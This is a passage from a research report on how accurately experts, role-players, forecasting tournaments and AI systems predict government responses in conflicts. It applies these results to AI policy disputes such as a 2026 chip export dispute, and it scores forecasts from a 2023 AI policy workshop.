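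| Supermarket sales | 33 | 5 (42) | 38 (17) | 23 (13) | 75 (12) |
| Iraq–Syria water | 33 | 45 (11) | 50 (8) | 75 (8) | 90 (10) |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 68 (22) | 73 (15) | 50 (14) | 82 (22) |
| Average of conflicts | 28 | 29 (169) | 32 (106) | 31 (101) | 62 (105) |

People expected more of the experts. Before giving talks on forecasting, Green and Armstrong told 77 listeners, among them academics, police educators and conflict managers, that random choice would be right 28% of the time. The listeners expected novices to be right 30% of the time, experts 45% and game theorists 50%.

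To test whether the experts had beaten chance, Green and Armstrong treated each conflict as one observation. The experts did better than chance in five conflicts and worse in three, and the differences add up to 32 percentage points in their favour. If they had been guessing, each difference could just as easily have gone the other way, which gives 256 possible combinations. With the rounded figures in the table, 78 of these add up to at least 32 points, so guessing would produce a result this good or better about 30% of the time (P = 0.30). The experts may still have a small real advantage, but confirming an average of four points per conflict would take about 800 independent cases.

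The experts' accuracy ranged from 0% on the takeover to 73% on the nurses' dispute. Without the nurses' dispute, their average falls to 26%, compared with 27% for chance. Students scored 68% on the nurses' dispute, so the experts probably did well on it because the question was easy.

The worst results came from errors that most of the experts shared. Only two of the 20 expert forecasts predicted that the Dutch government would give in to the artists. None of the eight experts or seven game theorists expected Alltel to settle for the mobile business, so consulting more of them would have made an executive more confident in a wrong answer.

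She also couldn't have found the better forecasts by looking for experienced experts. Those with less than five years in conflict management were right in 36% of 57 forecasts, and those with more were right in 29% of 48. These results give no reason to prefer the more experienced experts, but they also don't show that experience makes forecasts worse, because the seven-point gap has a standard error of about nine points even if all the forecasts were independent.

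Green, citing H. R. Arkes's review of research on overconfidence, calls the link between confidence and accuracy tenuous. An official may therefore gain little by listening to the most confident adviser.

Green and Armstrong also tried to get forecasters to think in base rates. They randomly divided 52 students into two groups. One group chose the most likely decision, and the other imagined 100 similar situations and estimated how many would end in each decision. Both groups were right 33% of the time. Asking for frequencies did not give the students any actual past cases, so we can infer little from the experiment about base rates taken from a real record.

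### The one dispute between states

In 1975 Syria dammed the Euphrates and began filling the reservoir, which reduced the flow of water to Iraq. Iraq depended almost entirely on the river. Both countries were military dictatorships aligned with the Soviet Union, and both massed troops on the border. Saudi Arabia called them together to mediate. Participants had to predict whether Iraq would declare war, Iraq would bomb the dam, or Syria would release more water voluntarily, which is what happened.

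This conflict is the most similar of the eight to a dispute over AI chips, because one government controlled something another badly needed and neither could appeal to a court. Four of the eight experts were right, compared with six of the eight game theorists and nine of the ten role-play groups. If eight people guessed at random among three options, four or more would be right about a quarter of the time.

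The experts' 50% is also less impressive because students did about as well. In Green's 2005 paper, which combines several rounds of student forecasts, 51% of 35 novices got the water dispute right. Anyone who assumed that governments usually stop short of war would also have chosen correctly. Role-players and game theorists did much better than chance on this dispute, but one dispute is not enough to tell whether they would do so again.

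*Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, a press release from the study's publisher, INFORMS, quotes Green applying the research to how Western leaders should deal with Iran's nuclear ambitions. This application relies heavily on the other seven conflicts, none of which was between governments.

### Simulated interaction

In simulated interaction, people play the parties to a conflict, and the decision they reach is the forecast. Green's method began with written descriptions of the conflict and of each role, and a list of possible decisions. Each participant read one role and adopted it before reading about the conflict. They then formed groups with one person per role, put on name badges and introduced themselves in character.

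The groups acted out the dispute from the point where the description ended. They could hold formal meetings, talk privately and improvise, as long as they stayed in character and kept to the facts. In the nurses' dispute, two players represented management, two represented the union and one was a mediator. If the two sides had not agreed after 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator's help, because employment law had imposed a similar requirement in the real dispute. Most sessions took an hour or less.

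At the end of the simulation, each group matched its decision to one of the listed options. If a group ran out of time, its members recorded what they thought it would have decided. Each group's decision is a forecast, and the most common decision across several groups can serve as a combined forecast.

Role-players were wrong in 38% of forecasts, compared with 68% for experts, a 44% reduction in error. Role-players were more accurate than both the experts and the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If role-players and game theorists were equally accurate, the role-players would be expected to do better in all eight only once in 256 tries.

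Green and Armstrong argue that conflicts are too complex to think through. The parties respond to each other many times and change as they do so, and each side may disagree internally. A forecaster has to imagine all of this, whereas role-players make an offer and get a reply. The students needed a good description of the conflict to do this, but not much knowledge of nursing or steel.

The combined forecasts were right in seven of the eight conflicts, while the game theorists' most common answer was right in three. The exception was the artists' protest, where 13 of the 14 groups still reached the actual decision or a similar one. The seven out of eight can't fairly be compared with the experts' 32%, which counts individual forecasts. Eight conflicts is also a small sample. A method that was right in only 60% of conflicts would get at least seven of eight right about one time in ten.

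Role-play can be useful even when its most common answer is wrong. *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) describes an earlier study of negotiations between a forecasting institute and the publisher John Wiley over journal royalties. The contract was cancelled, which unaided judges had given a 12% chance and role-plays 42%. Both methods rated agreement more likely than not, but only the role-play estimate was high enough that a sensible manager would have prepared for a breakdown.

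But managers may ignore a simulation that contradicts their beliefs. After the New Zealand government split up its electricity generator, Contact Energy had its executives role-play rival firms in the new market. The executives rejected the result because they expected those firms to behave differently. A manager told Green that the role-play had "already foretold the future", as the company found out to its detriment. This is only an anecdote, but unlike the eight conflicts, it involves firms adapting to a new government policy.

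### Structured analogies

When people compare a dispute with an earlier one, they usually pick whichever comes to mind. Structured analogies make the comparison systematic. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) asked experts to list as many similar past cases as they could, rate how similar each was to the present dispute, and match each past outcome to one of the listed decisions. An administrator then worked out the forecast from these answers, so the experts supplied the evidence but didn't make the final prediction.

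An analyst forecasting China's response to the November 2026 chip rule might have listed two American measures as analogies. Wider chip curbs preceded China's minerals ban of December 2024, and the Affiliates Rule preceded its rare-earth restrictions of October 2025. If she matched both outcomes to "new export controls", the administrator would forecast new controls. Her similarity ratings would affect the forecast only if she also listed a case with a different outcome, such as one in which China chose to protect a truce.

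On the eight conflicts, 46% of forecasts made using structured analogies were right, compared with 32% of forecasts by unaided experts. When experts could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, accuracy rose to 60%. Discussing the problem with other people did not help.

The 60% should be treated with caution because experts who can name two relevant cases and have worked on one may be better forecasters whatever method they use. Still, this condition is easy to check before asking for a forecast, unlike the experts' true ability. No expert can have direct experience of an earlier AI agreement, so the closest analogy would have to come from a field like arms control or export controls, and people could dispute how similar it is.

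### The commentaries and Green's reply

Green's 2002 article appeared with commentaries. According to Green, two of them, one by Ido Erev and colleagues and another by Paul Goodwin, suggested that game theorists might forecast some types of conflict better than others. If so, the original selection of conflicts could have been unfair to game theorists.

Green (2002) replied the same year, in *Embroiled in a conflict*, that the objections did not threaten his conclusion. He added that a replication by advocates of game theory would be valuable and that testing more conflicts would allow greater confidence.

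He then looked for conflicts that game theorists would be likely to study. He inferred from five studies that applied game theory to real disputes that game theorists favoured civil unrest, responses to a new competitor, shared resources, and contests between a few familiar parties who deal with each other repeatedly. The takeover, the water dispute and the job-grading dispute fitted these preferences.

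Game theorists averaged 39% on the three new conflicts, up from 26% on the earlier five. On the new conflicts, students using unaided judgment scored 33% and role-players scored 63%. Most of the game theorists' improvement came from the water dispute, since they scored 0% on the takeover. They may well be good at disputes over shared resources, but Green tested only one such dispute.

The game theorists may also have used little game theory. Green had five economics students read the game theorists' descriptions of their methods and rate from 0 to 10 how far they had applied game theory, and the average was 2.2. Answers that showed more knowledge of game theory were right 48% of the time, compared with 33% for the rest, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Green accepted that he had tested the judgment of game theorists, and that testing the theory would take a study that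 required them to build formal models.

Reviewers had complained that the study had too few participants. Armstrong answered in a commentary that a survey of experts needs only five to 20 people, because experts are predicting other people's behaviour rather than reporting their own. This is reasonable for estimating what experts think about one conflict, but the small number of conflicts limited the study more.

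Armstrong also argued that the design favoured game theorists, because they had volunteered while many of the students were a captive audience in class. He proposed leaving out one of the six original conflicts, Panalba, in which the directors of a drug company faced a conflict with the consumers of one of its products. He thought it did not simulate an interaction, because no one played the consumers or the regulator. Green accepted this and excluded the case from his 2005 comparison.

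Excluding Panalba matters because it was the only conflict on which game theorists beat role-players, by 84% to 76%. Students using unaided judgment got 34% on it. Game theorists averaged 37% over the six original conflicts, but 28% when Panalba is left out. Adding it to the later eight gives about 37% for game theorists and 63% for role-players, so role-players still do better.

Panalba may, however, be among the more relevant cases for predicting how firms respond to AI rules. A company can often decide alone whether to keep selling a chip. Green cites the economist Herbert Gintis's view that people act more like the self-interested decision-makers of economic theory when they are not facing an opponent in person. In such cases, an adviser may predict the decision fairly well by asking what would make the company the most money.

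### How far the results can be trusted

The evidence comes from one small research group that already favoured role-play. Armstrong promoted the method before Green's study, supplied much of the study's data, and later co-wrote the study of experts. He also discloses that he expected reviewers to reject Green's 2002 article, so, with the editor's permission, he told Green that the journal would accept it if Green responded reasonably to any substantive concerns. The reviewers still criticised the paper, but they had less power than usual to stop it. Armstrong thought that someone who believed in game theory should repeat the work.

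Disguising the conflicts also meant that a specialist on Iraq could not use what she knew about its leaders, because she wasn't told that the country was Iraq. The experts in this study knew about types of conflict, but a government worried about Beijing's response will consult a China specialist. The results are therefore stronger evidence against the value of general expertise in conflict than against the value of knowing the parties in detail. Tournaments with questions about named countries provide better evidence on how much that detailed knowledge helps.

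Green and Armstrong could not control how hard the experts worked either. The game theorists reported spending an average of nearly 40 minutes on each of the original conflicts. In the combined data, those who took 40 minutes or longer were right 30% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were quicker, so extra time with the same short description didn't help. The study can't show how accurate an adviser would be with several weeks, access to intelligence reports and colleagues to argue with.

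Another difficulty is that the scores depend on how the options are divided. For the football dispute, 15 of the game theorists' 17 forecasts predicted a strike. But short, medium and long strikes were separate options, and the forecasts were split about evenly among them, so only 29% counted as correct. Those forecasts would still have been very helpful to an insurer deciding whether to sell the players cover against a strike.

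Green dealt with this by asking five people to rate how useful each option would have been as a forecast, from 0 to 10. The game theorists' choices averaged 4.3, barely above the 4.1 expected from random choice, and the role-players' averaged 6.6. Giving partial credit therefore barely changes the comparison between the two methods. The ratings also exposed a problem with the scoring, because for three of the eight conflicts, including the water dispute, most raters thought that none of the options fully matched what had happened.

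For six of the eight conflicts, the researchers wrote the options after the dispute had ended. In a live dispute, someone has to think of the real outcome before it happens. A list written in mid-November 2026 might easily have included China restoring its minerals ban or negotiating, but not imposing export controls on robots. Every forecaster choosing from that list would then have been wrong, however good their method. Role-players may have an advantage because they can invent a decision that no one has listed.

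### Language models as role-players

Language models could replace students as the role-players. One copy of a model would play the US Commerce Department and another would play China's Commerce Ministry. They would exchange proposals and threats until they reached a decision, and researchers could repeat the exercise hundreds of times. If China imposed new export controls in 60% of runs, researchers could treat that as a 60% forecast and score it against the real outcome.

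This would save only a modest amount of money. Green estimated that writing an accurate description of a conflict takes about 40 hours, and that running ten role-plays with students costs the equivalent of about ten more hours of an expert's time. Hundreds of runs would also be worth less than hundreds of independent forecasts, because if a model's outputs reflect a false assumption that Beijing always retaliates, most of the runs will contain the same mistake.

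Researchers have put language models in the role of governments. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) simulates a crisis between the United States, China and Taiwan in which the American player can cut exports of semiconductor technology to China by 10% or 50%, or stop them. These three options are rated from medium to high severity and listed alongside military ones. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) builds on earlier work that placed models in simulated crises and scored how far they escalated.

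Such experiments can show that a model is too aggressive, or that two models behave differently. They do not measure forecasting accuracy unless the researchers compare the simulated decision with one a real government made. A model that seldom escalates might look responsible but be a poor substitute for a leader who escalates often.

The instructions may also affect the result. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) gave a model 20 variations of a crisis prompt, changing the crisis, the country the model was advising, and whether it was advising a president or making decisions that would take effect automatically. Anyone using a model to forecast Chinese policy would need to try similar variations. If the model responded differently to the same chip rule depending on which of these two roles it was given, the forecast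 would partly reflect the wording of the prompt.

Repeating Green's experiment with a language model would be difficult because he put the conflict descriptions online and published the outcomes. A model may have learned both in training, and changing the names again might not stop it from recognising the story. A better test would use disputes that began after the model's training data ended, with the options written before the outcome was known, and would put the same questions to experts and human role-players. The November 2026 chip dispute would qualify for any model trained before it, but it is only one conflict.

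## Expert records in forecasting world politics

The specialists in Green and Armstrong's experiment did little better than guessing, but they didn't know which countries and companies they were forecasting. Other researchers have scored forecasts of real events in named countries, and their accuracy ranged from poor to very good, depending heavily on the questions.

### Tetlock's political experts

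The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting forecasts from people who studied politics and economics for a living, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) counts about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, on topics such as the risk of war between states and the growth of emerging markets. Most of the questions were about outcomes one to five years ahead.

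*Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of the book, describes the method. Each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or gaining ground at the next election. Experts divided ten points among the outcomes, and Tetlock compared their scores with the score for giving each outcome a probability of one third. The experts barely beat equal probabilities. They did no better in their own field than outside it, and years of experience didn't help. Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than the experts, but a simple rule that recent trends would continue did better than the experts, and statistical models did much better still.

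Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, say that the experts had trouble beating base rates for changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Base rates are a harder standard than chance, and they reject the summary, often repeated, that the experts did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. The finding is still discouraging for AI governance, where many forecasts concern changes of policy.

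The average also combines two groups of experts with different records. According to a passage from Tetlock's later book *Superforecasting*, reproduced in Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting*, one group did no better than random guessing, while the other beat it and only just beat rules like "always predict no change". Tetlock called the better forecasters foxes, because they drew on many ideas and changed their minds readily. The others, whom he called hedgehogs, applied one big theory to everything. When an outcome surprised them, foxes revised their beliefs 59% as far as probability theory required, and hedgehogs only 19%. An official choosing an adviser might therefore learn more from how candidates handle contrary evidence than from their years in the field.

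Foxes were especially prone to overestimating probabilities when they considered detailed scenarios. When Tetlock asked experts whether Quebec would leave Canada, their probabilities added up to 100%. After he split the question into scenarios involving elections, referendums and recessions, the total averaged 158%, and for foxes it reached 209%. When the foxes had to scale their numbers back to 100%, they were no more accurate than the hedgehogs. A planner who lists a dozen ways that China might retaliate could easily overestimate the total chance of retaliation in the same way.

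The economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock asked experts only hard questions. The study left out outcomes that any informed person would rule out, so experts couldn't show how much they knew. The stakes were also low. Tetlock had to promise anonymity to get professionals to take part, and he and his colleagues concede that the study wasn't designed to bring out people's best performance. The results probably give a fair picture of experts' quick answers to reporters, but a poorer one of advice they have worked on for weeks.

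### The US intelligence community's tournament

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began a four-year tournament to find out how accurate forecasts of world politics could be. Five university-based groups competed for the lowest Brier score. The questions covered topics such as oil prices, clashes between China and Japan, and changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. According to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019), the organisers chose questions for which a sensible probability estimate lay between 10% and 90%.

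The winning group was the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to run. Most of its forecasters did not need to be specialists. It recruited volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree through professional societies, alumni associations and blogs, and paid them the same whether or not they were accurate. In the first two years, participants made forecasts on 199 questions, which stayed open for about three months on average.

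Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned forecasters to different conditions. Some received 45 minutes of training in probability, which taught them to look for comparable past cases and avoid overconfidence. Some worked alone, and others shared articles and criticised each other's reasoning in online teams. After the first year, the researchers put the top 2% of forecasters, the original superforecasters, into five elite teams of 12.

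The table gives Brier scores from the second year for questions that stayed open at least a month. The scale runs from 0 to 2, so answering 50% to a yes-or-no question scores 0.50.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
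| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The first column is the most relevant for an official who must decide before a rival reacts. In the week it covers, untrained people working alone did only a little better than someone who said 50% every time, though the comparison is rough because some questions had more than two options. Superforecasters had roughly half as much error. By the last week everyone had improved, presumably because news had made many answers clearer.

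Tetlock and colleagues credit training with a gain of about 10% and teamwork with another 10%. They attribute roughly 10% of their forecasters' advantage over rival programmes to recruiting and keeping better people. They also say that better statistical methods of combining forecasts added 35% over a plain average. These percentages can't be added because each uses a different comparison.

Random assignment makes the evidence on training and teams strong. The evidence on superforecasters is harder to interpret because they differed from everyone else in several ways. They had talent, a prestigious title and talented colleagues, and they made 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. Luck alone does not explain their success, because lucky forecasters would have slipped back towards the average in the second year and the superforecasters did not. *The Psychology of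 Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) also reports that skill was consistent over time, and that cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness predicted it.

A few of the questions were conditional, but the published scores pool them with the rest. We therefore can't tell from the tournament whether superforecasters predict a government's response to a new rule as well as they predict elections and oil prices.

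### Why averaging works

If several people forecast the same event, the squared error of their average is

(p̄ − o)² = average of (pᵢ − o)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

where pᵢ is each person's probability, p̄ is the average probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The last term measures how much the forecasters disagree. Suppose that three analysts put the chance of Chinese retaliation at 20%, 50% and 80%, and China retaliates. Their squared errors are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04, which average 0.31. The average forecast is 50%, with an error of 0.25.

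An averaged forecast never scores worse than its contributors do on average, although the best contributor may well beat it. Averaging helps most when people make different mistakes, and gains nothing when they all give the same forecast. In Tetlock's study, the average hedgehog forecast was more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs, because their extreme views partly cancelled out.

A plain average can also be too cautious. Suppose two analysts start at 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that raises her estimate to 70%. Someone who had both pieces would multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3, and get about 84%. For this reason, the Good Judgment Project used a formula that pushed averages towards 0% or 100%. But if the two analysts had read the same embassy cable, 70% would have been right, so whoever combines the forecasts needs to know how much evidence the forecasters share.

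The project's best formulas gave the actual outcome a probability above 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. This figure somewhat overstates their accuracy, because a question whose answer became obvious early counted as a new success every day until it closed. Averaged forecasts also aren't always more accurate than individual ones. *Too soon to tell*, a commentary on the US intelligence community's internal prediction market (in which people bet on events and the price serves as a combined forecast), reports that individuals' personal forecasts were as accurate as the market's.

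Even well-trained teams missed events that depended on one person's act. In September 2011, the tournament asked whether a deadly confrontation involving government forces would take place in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate, and lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 and untrained people working alone scored 1.31, where higher scores are worse. It was still reasonable to lower the forecast as time ran out, and a single surprise does not show that 15% or 20% was wrong.

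### Canada's intelligence analysts

The most encouraging record comes from people who forecast as part of their job. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) examined 1,514 forecasts written between 2005 and 2011 by 15 analysts in the Middle East and Africa division of the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit. The analysts gave numerical probabilities in the internal versions of their reports, and two specialists from outside the division later determined what had happened.

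The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their Brier score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.074. Always forecasting the overall base rate would have scored 0.240, so the skill score was 69%. Mandel and Barnes calculate that the forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in Tetlock's study. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at telling which events would happen.

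If anything, the analysts were too cautious. Events they called 75% likely happened closer to 90% of the time. A government that kept a record of forecasts and outcomes could correct new forecasts before sending them to ministers, though a correction that works for one office might make another's forecasts worse.

Several differences could explain why these analysts did so much better than Tetlock's experts. Their forecasts looked no more than about a year ahead, whereas many of his looked up to five. The published forecasts also drew on several people's judgment, because a manager reviewed each one and analysts normally consulted other experts and officials while drafting. Mandel and Barnes think that having to defend their judgments to sceptical readers made the analysts more careful.

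The analysts also chose what to forecast, so they could leave out questions they couldn't answer, whereas Tetlock's experts had to answer whatever he asked. In one published example, an analyst judged it "very unlikely" that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Anyone who simply predicted no change would have made the same forecast. Mandel and Barnes didn't compare the analysts with a no-change forecast, so we can't tell how much of the 69% came from correctly predicting no change.

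The analysts probably had real ability, and their accuracy was not just a result of easy topics. Even the forecasts that outside coders rated as harder separated events from non-events well. A larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts and found no support for easy topics explaining most of the skill. However, a coder's rating of difficulty is a poor substitute for the missing baseline.

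The main analysis also left out about 20% of the forecasts with numerical probabilities because their wording was too vague to mark the outcomes as true or false. Including these forecasts with partial credit raised the Brier score to 0.090, which is still very good.

The study left out conditional forecasts, which is a more serious gap for AI governance because a warning about how Beijing would respond to a chip rule would normally be conditional. About 580 of the 3,881 judgments in the reports (15%) were conditional. The analysts put no numbers on them, and nobody scored them.

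### Forecasts over 25 years

An international AI agreement would have to last for years, and few researchers have waited long enough to score forecasts over such periods. Tetlock collected long-range forecasts in 1988 and 1997, and he and his colleagues scored them after the last 25-year forecasts came due in 2022.

In 1988 and 1997, forecasters in the study estimated the probability that countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and back the declaration with a test within the next 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also estimated the probability that countries' borders would change through secession, war or negotiation over the same periods. The 13 forecasters in 1988 included four specialists in nuclear proliferation. The 34 in 1997 included 11 proliferation specialists and nine specialists in borders and secession, with some people counted as both. The rest were well-educated generalists.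 Forecasters spent about a minute on each country.

The table gives Brier scores on the scale from 0 to 1, with base rates that the researchers calculated from the actual outcomes.

| Topic and period | No change | Base rate | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Proliferation, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Proliferation, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
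| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Over 25 years, proliferation specialists had less than half the error of the no-change forecast. They gave an average probability of 72% to countries that went on to declare and test a weapon and 9% to those that didn't, while generalists gave 52% and 13%. When specialists put a country above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. Specialists in borders had no advantage over generalists, though both beat the no-change forecast.

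These results depend on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status, and Pakistan's tests in 1998 followed India's. Tetlock and colleagues tested the specialists' advantage on 126 combinations of country, starting year and period, but many of these describe the same event. Pakistan, for example, appears in both starting years and in several periods. The result is therefore less certain than the test suggests.

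Proliferation is still the closer parallel to AI agreements. In both cases, a government decides whether to pursue a technology that other governments want to limit, and needs specialised equipment that outsiders can try to monitor. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that much of the specialists' judgment might reduce to a few questions: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it feels its survival is threatened, whether alliances or treaties could reassure it, and whether sanctions or aid could persuade it to stop. An analyst could ask much the same about a country facing compute controls. Researchers have fewer reliable principles for predicting border changes, which often depend on separatist movements and local wars.

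The parallel with AI agreements is limited, partly because a nuclear test is hard to miss, whereas a government could break a limit on AI training inside an ordinary data centre. By 1988 specialists had also watched countries pursue or abandon nuclear weapons for four decades, and nobody has a comparable history for AI agreements. Finally, the forecasts covered countries' eventual nuclear status, not their responses to a particular treaty or sanction. A negotiator could know that Pakistan would probably test a weapon, which is useful, without knowing which offer might stop it.

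Long-lasting agreements pose a further problem because small risks accumulate. If the chance that a state leaves an agreement is f in each period, and the periods are independent, the chance that it leaves within T periods is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ. A 10% risk every five years comes to 41% over 25 years. Most people in the study whose five-year estimates were 10% or more gave longer-term estimates that were too low by this formula, though proliferation specialists came closest to it. An official who has a five-year estimate may do better to calculate the longer-term risk from it, if she has reason to think the risk is steady.

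In 1997 the specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5%, and other forecasters put it at 13%. No country used one, so the specialists scored better, but a single nuclear attack would have reversed that ranking. Good long-run scores in a peaceful period are therefore weak evidence that the same people would give adequate warning of a catastrophe.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

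More recent forecasts included AI. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biological risks for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. They concerned AI benchmarks, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons.

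The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and specialists forecasting in their own fields had nearly identical accuracy. The best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could be due to chance. Superforecasters and specialists both easily beat educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did worse than two rules that require no expertise, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or about slow trends, which such rules predict well.

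The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. It seems to have beaten the no-change forecast, although the evidence is weak, and it didn't beat the trend. An official with a panel of advisers should prefer their median forecast to the opinion of whichever one she consults, though on questions like these she might have done as well by extrapolating the trend.

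Specialists and superforecasters had equal overall scores but differed widely on AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Specialists had given this a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four measures of AI progress, specialists gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%. These four results can't establish that specialists are generally better at forecasting AI, because they may all reflect the same mistake about how fast it would improve. That mistake could also affect forecasts of responses to governance agreements, because a government that sees AI improving faster than expected may care much more about getting chips.

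None of the 38 questions were about trade retaliation, compliance with an AI agreement, or similar topics. The tournament is also little help in choosing whom to trust about the distant future, because participants' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks.

### AI forecasting systems in 2026

AI systems built on language models now compete with skilled human forecasters. They search the news, gather data and produce probabilities with written reasons. Earlier systems did much worse than those forecasters on ForecastBench, a regularly updated benchmark. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) lists a Brier score of 0.107 for the leading earlier system on one set of questions and 0.074 for the superforecasters' median. The paper reports that its own system was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, but calls the benchmark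 relatively easy.

In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI models, but projected that the models might overtake them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably matched skilled humans on ForecastBench (Telling the Future, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*).

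Parity here means that researchers couldn't detect a difference, so a modest gap in either direction may remain. The Cup is also weaker evidence than its headline suggests. Telling the Future, whose writer works with one of the AI forecasting companies, describes such tournaments as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests. Even so, AI systems have done well enough to give officials without access to superforecasters a serious and much faster alternative for ordinary questions.

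Some of those questions are close to AI policy. One in the summer Cup was whether an American state or EU country would restrict the development of data centres. That question is about whether a government will adopt a restriction, and these overall rankings don't measure how well the systems predict a government's response to another government's rule.

The closest evidence is on conditional questions, and it is less favourable. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes an earlier test by the Forecasting Research Institute in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. They seemed not to fully understand the questions. Models have improved since, but the experts interviewed thought the models were still worse than top superforecasters at such questions, and wouldn't guess whether they were better than an average intelligent person.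 The institute is preparing a new benchmark to find out.

According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, the forecasting company Mantic already gives a large American company scenarios for how regulation in its industry might develop, and has worked for the British government. The article gives no accuracy figures for those scenarios.

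## The 2023 AI Pathways workshop, scored in 2026

In spring 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI, brought together about 20 people for two days to forecast AI policy. Some were specialists in AI or AI policy, and others were professional forecasters working with Metaculus. The deadlines for several of their forecasts have passed, so we can now compare those forecasts with what governments did.

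*AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) describes how the organisers began with four scenarios for 2030. In one, society had decided not to build anything much more capable than GPT-4, and in another, AI had driven humanity extinct. Specialists suggested developments that would push the world towards each scenario. The organisers then looked for government policies and joint actions by AI developers relevant to the twenty or so most important developments, and wrote questions about those policies and actions. Teams of specialists, each with at least one professional forecaster, answered the questions.

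On average, five or six people answered each question, and the published probabilities are medians. When five people answer, the median is one person's number, so it can move by several points if one person changes their mind. Aldred warns that the forecasts have "low to moderate resilience". He doesn't publish individual answers, so readers can't check whether the specialists or the professional forecasters did better.

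The table lists six of the policy forecasts and their status in early December 2026. The outcomes, and the scores later in this section, are this report's judgments, not official Metaculus rulings.

| Forecast | Deadline | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required reporting of large training runs | 2026 | 15% | Yes if brief adoption counts, otherwise no |
| US president publicly opposes an AI race | 2025 | 8.5% | Provisionally no |
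| Chinese president publicly opposes an AI race | 2025 | 5% | Provisionally no |
| Limits on computing capacity | 2027 | 15% | Open |
| Limits on programmatic model access | 2027 | 7% | Open |
| Enforced usage-tracking firmware for chips | 2028 | 7% | Open |

Aldred gives each deadline only as a year, so "by 2026" could mean before 2026 began or before it ends. The participants considered limits on programmatic access, which would restrict how software sends requests to a language model. They were thinking of programs like Auto-GPT, which carry out tasks by calling a language model repeatedly and might learn to improve their own code. They put the chance of such self-improvement at 90% without the limits and 67% with them.

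### The reporting requirement

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, less than six months after Metaculus published the forecasts. The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing or intending to develop AI models with potentially dangerous uses. Companies had to describe their current and planned training, say who held the trained models, and share safety test results. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

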